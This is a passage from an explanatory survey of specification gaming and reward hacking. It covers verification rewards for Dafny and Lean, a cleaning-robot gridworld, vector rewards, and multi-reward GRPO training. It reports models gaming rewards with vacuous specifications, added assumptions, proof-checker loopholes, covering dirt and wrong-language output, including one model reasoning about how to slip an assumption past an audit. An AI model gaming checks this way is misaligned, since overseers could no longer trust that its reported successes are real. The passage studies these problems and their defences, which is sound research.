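With a valid proof, the weak specification earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. But "ensures true" earns 0.50 without rejecting any spectests, while a careful specification whose proof fails, perhaps because it lacks one loop invariant, earns only 0.20. The training algorithm samples eight answers per program and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven are careful specifications with failed proofs and one is "ensures true", the average is about 0.24, so training favours the vacuous answer and discourages the other seven. The pendulum's reward had a similar fault, because partial credit let it earn more reward for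 the easier behaviour of stopping short of its target.

Huang and colleagues added two safeguards. A candidate scores zero if it contains an "assume" statement or changes the program. It also scores zero if its annotations are trivial, such as "ensures true" or "requires false". The second safeguard can miss trivial annotations written in other ways. "Ensures m == m" is as empty as "ensures true", but it would score 0.50 if the filter checked only for the usual wording.

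They trained four versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All four had already been fine-tuned on Dafny examples. The main evaluation used 232 longer programs based on contest problems, which were not in the training set. These are the results for the largest model with eight attempts per program:

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | With a reward like Re:Form's | With the spectest reward |
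|---|---|---|---|
| Passed verification | 11.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Spectests rejected | 21.4% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Provably at least as strong as the reference | 6.5% | 7.8% | 9.1% |

The spectest reward did best on all three measures, but the model still failed to produce a verifiable specification for about five programs in six. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, passed verification more often (22.8%) and rejected slightly fewer spectests (26.3%).

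One method in the study shows how a reward based on comparison with a reference specification can stop encouraging improvement. The method searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference requires only that if the answer is true, the name is in the list, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward also required the answer to be true if the name was in the first position. This specification was stronger than the reference and so earned the full reward, although it rejected only five of eight spectests. The model trained on spectests applied the requirement to every position, and its specification rejected all eight.

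In ablations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with single attempts, Huang and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time. With the full reward, the verification rate was 4.4% and the spectest rejection rate was 22.2%. Without the spectest part, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%. Without the verification part, it rose to 29.4%, but the verification rate fell below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning.

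A specification with "ensures false" would earn the maximum score under the second variant because it rejects every pair, right or wrong. The verifier excludes that answer, and the spectests give the model a reason to write something stronger than "ensures true". The ablations didn't remove these two safeguards, so they don't show how often vacuous answers would have succeeded without them.

The spectests are also finite, so a specification that rejects all of them may still allow other wrong outputs. And they compare the specification with the program, not with what the programmer wanted. If the array method returned the smallest element by mistake, the highest-scoring specification would require it to return the smallest element.

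### Programs written to a given specification

Designers can supply the specification and ask the model only for the program, so that the model doesn't choose which statement to prove. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on Dafny versions of programming exercises. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

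Tan then read the answers that the system had logged for five validation tasks during training. They had become short and repetitive. In one task, about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result be non-negative, and the model's program returned 0. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called it.

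The first of these programs is wrong, but the second returns the right area, so a user would have no complaint. However, the reward no longer measures whether the model can write the algorithm. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from such answers.

To remove faulty tasks, Tan had a language model rate each one on its difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection, including 196 of the 677 programming exercises from the original source. On the filtered set, the average reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores partly reflect harder problems. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times improved from verifying 5.4% of tasks to a best of 32.5%.

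A fixed specification still leaves the model free to edit it or to assume what it should prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, added an audit that overrules the verifier. One check compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, clause by clause. The other looks for "assume" statements, unproved lemmas and instructions to skip part of the program. The scores put cheating below honest failure:

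| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Added an unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

An incomplete proof earns credit for the share of proof obligations it meets. Ma and colleagues count these obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise its share by adding easy ones.

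For tasks where the model writes only the annotations, Ma and colleagues also test whether these establish the intermediate steps of a known proof. Inserting those steps as extra loop invariants would have created a loophole. A verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that each iteration preserves them, so the inserted steps could be used in their own proof. When they tried this with deliberately empty annotations, a majority of the steps passed. When they inserted the steps as separate assertions instead, the pass rate fell to about a third of that.

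At the start of training on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The models hadn't yet learned from the reward, so these early failures may reflect carelessness with instructions more than gaming. The rate later fell to almost zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters, but it doesn't count any tricks the audit misses.

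One logged episode shows a model looking for such a trick. No program could meet the specification, so the model added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. The audit penalized the model, which in its next turn reasoned about whether an assumption phrased differently would pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the audit depends on how complete its list of forbidden constructs is, whereas the specification check compares against an exact original.

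Training raised the largest model's verification rate on unseen tasks. On DafnyBench, the rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% when the model wrote both code and proof. On SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe the behaviour needed to resolve real issues in Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. In another experiment, the model had to repair the project as well. At best, 88.1% of its proofs passed, but only 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The proof covers a separate model of the required behaviour, so the gap may come from the repair as well as from the specification.

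### Comparison with unit tests

Most coding rewards depend on unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The model had up to three attempts, saw the expected and actual outputs after each, and could withdraw without submitting code. A model that passed every test, including the wrong one, had gamed the specification.

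This was one of several kinds of task across eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every frontier model tested, all from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To isolate the effect of training, the study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, it quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Some of the earlier models struggled with the harder tasks, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability to carry out an exploit. Offering the model a way out, or telling it not to exploit the flaw, greatly reduced gaming but didn't end it.

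A wrong test and a wrong specification leave a model with different options. Suppose a test wrongly expects Max(4, 9) to return 4. A program can pass every test by returning 4 for that input and the larger number for all others. If the same error enters the Dafny specification as an extra postcondition, it contradicts the requirement that the result be at least as large as both inputs. No code can satisfy both, even with a special case, so the model has to give up, change the specification or add an assumption, as in the episode that Ma and colleagues describe. The last two are visible in the program's text, whereas a special case in ordinary code can be harder to distinguish from legitimate handling of an unusual input.

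But the contradiction appears only because the original postconditions were complete. The cowbell specification required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned 0 would pass verification, though a single unit test with a correct non-zero answer would catch it.

### Theorems that state the wrong thing

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a theorem into a formal language. In Lean, a widely used system for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each step. Researchers measure language models by how many formal statements the models can prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel checks the proof of the formal statement but not whether that statement matches the original problem.

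Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. As a result, "If x − y = 0, then x = y" is true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers. Other mismatches come from omissions, as when a problem asks for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the formal version includes only the inequality.

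A statement can also be vacuous. One combinatorics problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of an object. Under the formal definition, a smaller period trivially existed, so the assumptions contradicted each other. A model could prove the theorem from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such faults, for example by looking for counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. The programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. For 398 of the warnings, the fault was proved mechanically. Several versions contain copies of the same problems and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not error rates.

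Faulty statements can lower a model's score as well as raise it. A missing goal makes a theorem easier to prove, but a missing assumption can make it false and therefore impossible to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems, alongside others that were simpler than the originals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected faulty statements and found that the errors had raised some scores and lowered others, so the number of faulty statements doesn't show how many proofs are hollow.

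Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 research papers into Lean by hand, and then reviewed each translation in depth. AI systems then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as printed. One gave an upper bound proportional to log ℓ without excluding ℓ = 1, where the bound is zero.

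The team checked the findings and corrected the statements before releasing them. By early October 2026, others had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Browning and colleagues also cite FormalConjectures, a larger collection whose maintainers have merged 511 corrections for 3,604 statements. An error rate of 11 in 50 after expert review suggests that choosing the right statement is a serious source of error even when nobody is trying to game anything.

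### Errors in the checkers

The claim about verifiers holds only if the checking is sound, and in practice a reward depends on more software than the kernel. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in "apply?", a command that suggests proof steps. The command could leave a gap in a proof while suppressing the usual warning, so the system reported success for a theorem the kernel had not properly verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning. They predict that provers trained this way will find and exploit any such loophole that increases their reward. The three proofs show that a model can benefit from a bug, but they do not establish that training taught it to look for one.

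Other loopholes are documented features. A command called "native_decide" settles a question by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it relies on the whole compiler being correct. People have used compiler bugs to prove "false" this way. If a benchmark file contains an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, a model can cite it instead of proving the theorem.

A sound kernel guarantees only that a proof follows from the accepted axioms. Someone still has to decide which axioms and commands to allow, and the surrounding software has to report the kernel's result correctly. The Lean community's comparator tool accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids "native_decide". It does not protect against faults like the "apply?" bug, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators use patched versions of Lean.

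## A cleaning robot with a separate cost signal

The reward for program specifications summed its partial scores, so an empty specification could outscore a careful one. A vector reward keeps such scores separate, which makes the trade-off visible, but the rule for combining them becomes another part of the objective that can go wrong.

### Four rules, four choices

Suppose a household robot has four possible policies, and the designer scores each from 0 to 100 for cleaning and for safety:

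| Policy | Cleaning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 95 | 20 |
| Brisk | 65 | 40 |
| Even | 50 | 50 |
| Timid | 5 | 90 |

No policy beats another on both scores, so the choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Weights: add the two scores, with equal weight | Rush, with 115 |
| Thresholds: count how many scores reach 50 | Even, the only one that reaches both |
| Priority order: maximise safety, and use cleaning only to break ties | Timid |
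| Constraint: maximise cleaning, with safety at least 40 | Brisk |

No choice of weights would give Brisk or Even the highest total. Rush has the highest total if cleaning gets more than about 44% of the weight, and Timid does if it gets less. A robot that ran Rush on two days in three, chosen at random, and Timid on the others would average 65 for cleaning and 43 for safety. Those averages are better than Brisk's scores, but on most days the robot's safety score would be 20.

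Training algorithms often enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that the algorithm adjusts as the agent learns. In this example, the agent maximises

cleaning + λ · (safety − 40)

The algorithm raises λ while safety is below 40 and lowers it while safety is above 40. At λ = 1, Rush scores highest, with 75 points. At λ = 1.5, Timid scores highest, with 80. Timid overtakes Rush at about λ = 1.29, and Brisk never scores highest at any value, so the algorithm would swing between Rush and Timid. If the designer fixes λ in advance, the objective is a weighted sum.

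Some rules also require memory. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must maximise whichever of two rewards is lower, and chooses at each step which one to collect. Its best choice depends on how much of each it has already collected.

### Whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that even a simple goal demands many abilities if the environment is rich enough. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are and encourage young children to make less mess. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with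 separate objectives, but AlphaZero learned them together.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but say that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of them. They also prefer a general method to specialised ones, because a solution to the general problem covers the special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the vector is the general case, since a scalar is a vector of length one. They point out that sometimes no weighting favours the best compromise, as with Brisk, and that no scalar can represent a strict priority order. A weighted sum also commits the agent to one trade-off. A car that learns from a single reward combining travel time, comfort, safety and fuel has to learn again if fuel prices rise. If it receives the four rewards separately, it can learn policies for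 many weightings in advance and switch between them immediately. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, have since extended the case for vector rewards to AI systems that serve people with differing values.

Vamplew and colleagues' most serious objection is that a single reward isn't enough to make general intelligence safe, even if it's enough to produce it. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects, and might therefore learn to use tools, quarry pebbles or build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

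The two positions conflict less than the titles suggest. Silver and colleagues predict which abilities will emerge, and distinguish this from the claim that rewards can express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation. Silver and colleagues also suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If so, a badly chosen reward could still produce a very capable agent, which supports the safety concern.

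Skalse and Abate's theorem about fixed weightings supports Vamplew and colleagues on expressiveness, but only for Markov rewards in a given state space. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley about the dispute, describes how to turn a threshold rule into a scalar reward. The designer keeps a running total for each objective, adds the totals to the state, and gives a single reward at the end of the episode. Vamplew and colleagues object that the agent then gets no guidance until the end, and that if it has the totals anyway, it may as well learn from them directly. These objections concern the method's practicality and leave open whether a scalar could do the job in principle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* later set out the conditions that goals must meet for a scalar reward to suffice.

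For specification gaming, it matters more whether designers make fewer mistakes with separate rewards. Vamplew and colleagues believe they do. In their own work on side effects, single-objective agents needed much more tuning on some problems to learn a safe policy. The researchers concede that agents with several objectives generally need more computation.

A reader of the post asked what splitting a reward into channels adds. The reply was that a single number covering every factor is very hard to write, that an agent may be unable to learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent can't adapt when people's values change. Splitting the reward doesn't fix a faulty channel, so a robot that can fool its dirt sensor can still do so when it also receives a safety score.

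### The limits of a vector

Vector rewards also have expressive limits, and the coin-tossing storeroom robot illustrates a general one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* proves that lower bounds on several rewards can separate a finite set of good policies from a finite set of bad ones if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' measures. With one reward and one bound, the condition is stricter, in that no weighted average of the good policies' measures can equal any weighted average of the bad policies' measures. The storeroom example fails this condition.

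The proof uses up to one reward for each bad policy, although a single reward can often exclude several. Miura doesn't give an algorithm for checking the conditions or finding the rewards. The construction also requires a list of the bad policies in advance. A designer who adds a separate penalty for each known exploit needs the same kind of list.

### Covering dirt and delivering it

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested such a penalty in CleaningGridWorld, a simulated five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. Each episode lasts 40 steps. The robot can move, vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt in its cell. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, which the robot has to take to the bin before it can pick up another.

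The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The sensor excludes the bin, so its count starts at 20 and can rise to 24. The true objective is the number of units that reach the bin.

The sensor's count rises by one whether the robot vacuums a dirty cell or covers it, and delivering the dirt adds nothing. Covering all four cells therefore scores as well as cleaning them and takes fewer steps. Osei confirmed this with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged a score of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the one that vacuumed it averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

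The repair adds a cost signal. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the last step. Every unit of dirt then ends up in one of four ways:

| What happens to the dirt | Rise in sensor count | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
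| It stays on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the rise in the sensor count equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives an identity for the whole episode:

proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" means the total rise in the sensor count. If some mechanism keeps the cost at or below a limit K, it follows that

true ≥ proxy − K

With K = 1, for example, a robot that raises the count by four must have delivered at least three units. This holds in every episode, not just on average. But the constraint limits only the gap between the two rewards, so a robot that does nothing also satisfies it.

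Osei trained two deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of Q-learning's table. The baseline learned from changes in the sensor count, with potential-based shaping to guide it towards dirt and the bin. The constrained agent's reward also subtracted twice the cost, so covering a cell earned 1 − 2 = −1. Osei reports these results for the final policies:

| Measure | Baseline | Constrained agent |
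|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Total rise in sensor count | 2 | 3 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The baseline's figures don't quite agree, because a rise of two from 20 should give 22. This doesn't affect the main result, which is that the baseline delivered nothing, while the constrained agent delivered half the dirt and covered none.

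### Whether the gaming stopped

Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated gaming, and describes the constrained agent's final policy as "free of concealment and abandonment behaviors entirely". The cost total contradicts that description. The agent never covered anything, so its cost of 1 can only mean that it was carrying dirt when the episode ended, which is Osei's definition of abandonment. It may have run out of time on the way to the bin, but the cost would be the same if it had never been going to deliver the dirt.

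Discounting also weakens the penalty for carrying dirt. The robot gets its point at pick-up, but the penalty of 2 comes only at the last step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.98 fourteen steps before the end. Leaving shaping aside, a robot that picks up dirt at that point or earlier and never delivers it still earns more than one that leaves the dirt alone. Delivering the dirt is better still because it avoids the penalty. But the network's input contains only the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, so the agent can't tell how many steps remain. The results don't show that the agent exploited this.

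Besides the penalty, the constrained agent also had longer training than the baseline (800 episodes instead of 500), and recordings of an honest policy made up half of each training batch. Osei added the recordings because a robot is much more likely to discover covering by accident than the long sequence of actions needed for a delivery. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the recordings, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the baseline's even with the penalty still in place. This suggests that the penalty discouraged covering but that the agent needed the recordings to learn to deliver. Osei doesn't report an agent trained with the recordings and no penalty, which would help to separate the two effects.

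Osei acknowledges that both agents trained and ran on a single layout, and makes no claim about other layouts. Osei attributes the constrained agent's two undelivered units to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid.

The experiment also doesn't compare a vector reward with a scalar one. Because Osei fixed the multiplier at 2, each agent learned from a single number per step. A designer could have written the same reward directly, giving 1 for picking up dirt, −1 for covering it and −2 for carrying it at the last step. The repair replaced a careless scalar reward with a more careful one. Writing the cost separately did make it easier to derive the identity and notice the remaining unit.

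The training signal contains the true reward in another form, although Osei stresses that the agent never receives that reward. By the identity, the proxy minus twice the cost equals the true reward minus the cost, apart from discounting and shaping. Anyone who can measure the cost can also calculate how much dirt the robot delivered. In a real house, measuring the cost would require equipment that can detect dirt under a rug or inside the robot, and the original problem was that the cheap sensor couldn't detect dirt in those places.

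### An exploit nobody listed

Osei wrote the cost signal knowing both of the ways in which the robot could cheat. Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt into a hallway outside the sensor's range. Each sweep would raise the count by one, deliver nothing and cost nothing. If U is the number of such sweeps, the identity and the bound become:

proxy = true + cost + U

true ≥ proxy − K − U

The designer doesn't know U, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Even with K = 0, the robot could sweep out all four units and get a perfect score. The penalty would also make sweeping more likely. A baseline agent might cover dirt or sweep it out, whichever is quicker, but the penalty deducts a point for covering, which leaves sweeping as the only shortcut.

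Osei notes that the identity depends on every unit of dirt ending up in one of the listed ways, and does not settle when other environments have a similar identity. The preprint suggests that AI tools for designing biological sequences have the same kind of gap, because a sequence can pass an automated toxicity screen without being safe. Listing all the ways to fool such a screen would be much harder than listing what a robot can do with four units of dirt.

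A constraint can rule out exploits without listing them. The designer could put a scale under the bin and require a certain weight of dirt, which would catch a robot that covers the dirt, sweeps it elsewhere or otherwise keeps it out of the bin. The robot might put other objects in the bin instead, but it would have to fool both the scale and the sensor. Vamplew and colleagues suggest using several independently specified rewards for this reason. The protection depends on the signals having different weaknesses.

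Vamplew and colleagues propose regular human review to handle situations that nobody foresaw. The agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs, an overseer chooses one, and people examine the results and adjust the objectives. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that recognises the parrot as an animal, but has never had to weigh animal safety against production, could ask a person or shut down. This works because animal safety is already one of its objectives. Sweeping dirt into the hallway would lower none of the cleaning robot's scores, so a reviewer would have to look in the hallway to notice it.

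### Loopholes in thresholds and priorities

Osei proposes replacing the fixed penalty with a hard cap on cost, but has not tested one. The cap could work by blocking certain actions or by ending the episode after K gaming events. Ending the episode would not be reliable. Suppose K = 1, and the robot picks up dirt in one cell and then covers another. The episode ends after the sensor count has risen by two, but the robot has delivered nothing. If the dirt in the robot counts as a cost, the total is 2, which breaks the cap. If it doesn't, the cost is 1, and the bound wrongly implies that the robot delivered at least one unit. To be safe, the cap would also have to stop the robot from picking up dirt it might not have time to deliver.

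Thresholds have a further problem, which is that the agent has no reason to do better once it has met one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a threshold as the value beyond which the user doesn't care about improvement. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as the minimum admissible value. These are different things, but the mathematics treats them alike. In the driving system, the objectives have a priority order, and the value Q of an action on each objective is cut off at a threshold τ:

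min(τ, Q)

Suppose a car's designer ranks safety above speed and sets the safety threshold at a 5% chance of a crash. One manoeuvre has a 4% chance and another has 0.1%. Both meet the threshold, so they tie on safety, and the car chooses the faster one even if that is the riskier one. The designer may have meant 5% only as the most risk they could tolerate, and still have preferred 0.1% to 4%.

The risk can also build up over a journey. The driving method checks the threshold separately in each state. Under its exact definition, which the algorithm only approximates, an action's value on that objective is the best outcome that could follow. A 4% crash risk at one junction is therefore acceptable, because the car could drive perfectly from then on. The same reasoning permits another 4% risk at the next junction. After 20 such junctions, the chance of having crashed is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about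 56%, even though every decision met the 5% limit.

A strict priority order avoids this indifference, but it lets the smallest gain on the first objective outweigh any loss on the second. In the household example, a robot that never moved and scored 90.01 for safety would rank above one that scored 90 for safety and 100 for cleaning. Learned values are estimates and almost never tie exactly, so small errors in the safety estimate would usually decide the robot's behaviour and the cleaning score would hardly matter. The designer could treat nearly equal safety scores as ties, but then the robot would again be indifferent to small differences in safety.

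Constraints can produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate's version ranks any two policies below the limit only by how close they come to it. If the limit were a safety score of 40 and a cluttered house made that unattainable, a robot would give up all its cleaning to raise its score from 39 to 39.1.

These rules can still be useful if the designer applies them to the right objective. The patrol robot avoided the loose wire because its highest priority was to be able to patrol forever, and its designer did want reliability to outweigh any gain in speed. A threshold on the main task can also be a safety measure. Vamplew and colleagues cite researchers who favour agents that aim for "enough" over agents that maximise without limit. The pebble collector would have much less reason to start quarrying if its reward stopped at 100 pebbles. But a threshold does not fix a faulty signal. The cleaning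 robot could reach a target of 24 by covering all four cells.

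## Several rewards at once in training language models

Engineers who train language models often want answers that are correct, short, readable and properly formatted. They score each quality separately and usually add the scores. In the most common training method, the influence of each reward depends on how much the model's answers differ on it. Rewards meant to count equally can therefore have very unequal effects.

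### From scores to training weights

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward usually comes once the answer is complete. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a reward model is only a proxy for those preferences. If training optimises the reward model's score too hard, the score can keep rising while people like the answers less, a problem called over-optimisation.

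Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Each answer gets a training weight (the technical term is "advantage"):

weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0 would give the same weights, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores removes their scale.

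### How a sum hides a reward

With several rewards, engineers usually add them and then apply the GRPO formula to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that this favours whichever reward varies most. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the training weight equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total.

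Suppose a translation model gets one reward for readability, with a standard deviation of 1, and another for accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005. The training weight therefore correlates 0.995 with the readability reward but only 0.10 with the accuracy reward.

This creates a loophole. A translation that is one standard deviation above average for readability and three below for accuracy has a total reward 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 above average. Training therefore makes the model more likely to produce that translation, even though it is among the least accurate in the group.

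MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. The same translation then gets 1 − 3 = −2, and training makes it less likely. Each reward now has a correlation of about 0.71 with the training weight.

### Chinese translations that weren't in Chinese

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Chinese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score had a flaw, in that it gave good marks to text that wasn't in Chinese at all. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, preferred the translations to those of the untrained model:

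| Training method | Output not in Chinese | Same, with a penalty for it | Preferred to untrained model | Same, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO did not change how readability was scored. It prevented most of the gaming because it made accuracy count as much as readability, and output that was not in Chinese scored lower on accuracy. A variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation did no better than GRPO, with 70.7% of its output not in Chinese, so the problem came from how GRPO adds the rewards together.

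The penalty columns show that changing the reward also solved the problem. When the readability score included a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO did almost as well as MO-GRPO. But someone had to notice the exploit before writing the penalty, while MO-GRPO doesn't require anyone to know about it.

In a related test on Japanese, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's average and spread once, on older data, and kept those values fixed throughout training. This also prevented the gaming. Fixed scaling is a weighted sum with better weights, so in this case the fix could still be expressed as a single reward. However, the spread differs between kinds of text, and a fixed scale can't adjust for that.

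### Short answers that are wrong

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate normalisation for a different reason, then rescales the result across the whole training batch. Suppose the model writes two answers, there are two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither. GRPO gives the better answer a weight of 0.71 and the other −0.71, whether the better answer earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives ±0.71 if it earns one and ±1.41 if it earns both, so the model learns more from an answer that does everything right.

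This gave modest gains in a test where models had to call external software tools. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

The maths experiments revealed a loophole that normalisation didn't close. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems, and under both methods the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern with three rewards and fixed weights. Answers with the right format and length but the wrong result quickly became dominant.

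Liu and colleagues first tried reducing the weight on length. Cutting it to three quarters or a half had little effect, and only a quarter clearly changed the model's behaviour. They then changed the reward itself, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct:

| Answer | Separate length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
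| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rule, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. The table below shows how a 7-billion-parameter model did on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
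| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a separate length reward, both methods left the model less accurate than before training. Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the untrained model, but with more long answers. The condition is part of the objective, but a scalar reward can still express it, since the last column of the first table can be written as a single number per answer.

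### What separate normalisation costs

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving rewards equal influence can be a problem when one objective matters more, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. Equal influence can also stop the model from learning. In a test on following general instructions, they combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. For Llama, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two conflicting rewards both matter.

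Another cost appears when the model has nearly mastered one of the rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format and half are correct. Because almost all the answers pass the format check, its standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the one failure look enormous:

| Answer | Weight from correctness | Weight from format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a format error | 0.97 | −3.75 | −2.78 |
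| Wrong, with the right format | −0.97 | 0.25 | −0.72 |

Training would discourage the correct answer almost four times as strongly as the wrong ones. If the format checker had made a mistake, the model would learn mainly from that mistake. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this for GRPO, in which the noise in each update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training runs, describes four failed attempts to use GDPO. It attributes two of the failures to separate normalisation diluting the signal for correctness, and recommends counting other rewards only when the answer is correct. None of the four runs beat a single reward that followed this rule. The runs are weak evidence against GDPO in general, because one ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, but the recommendation agrees with the maths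 results of Liu and colleagues.

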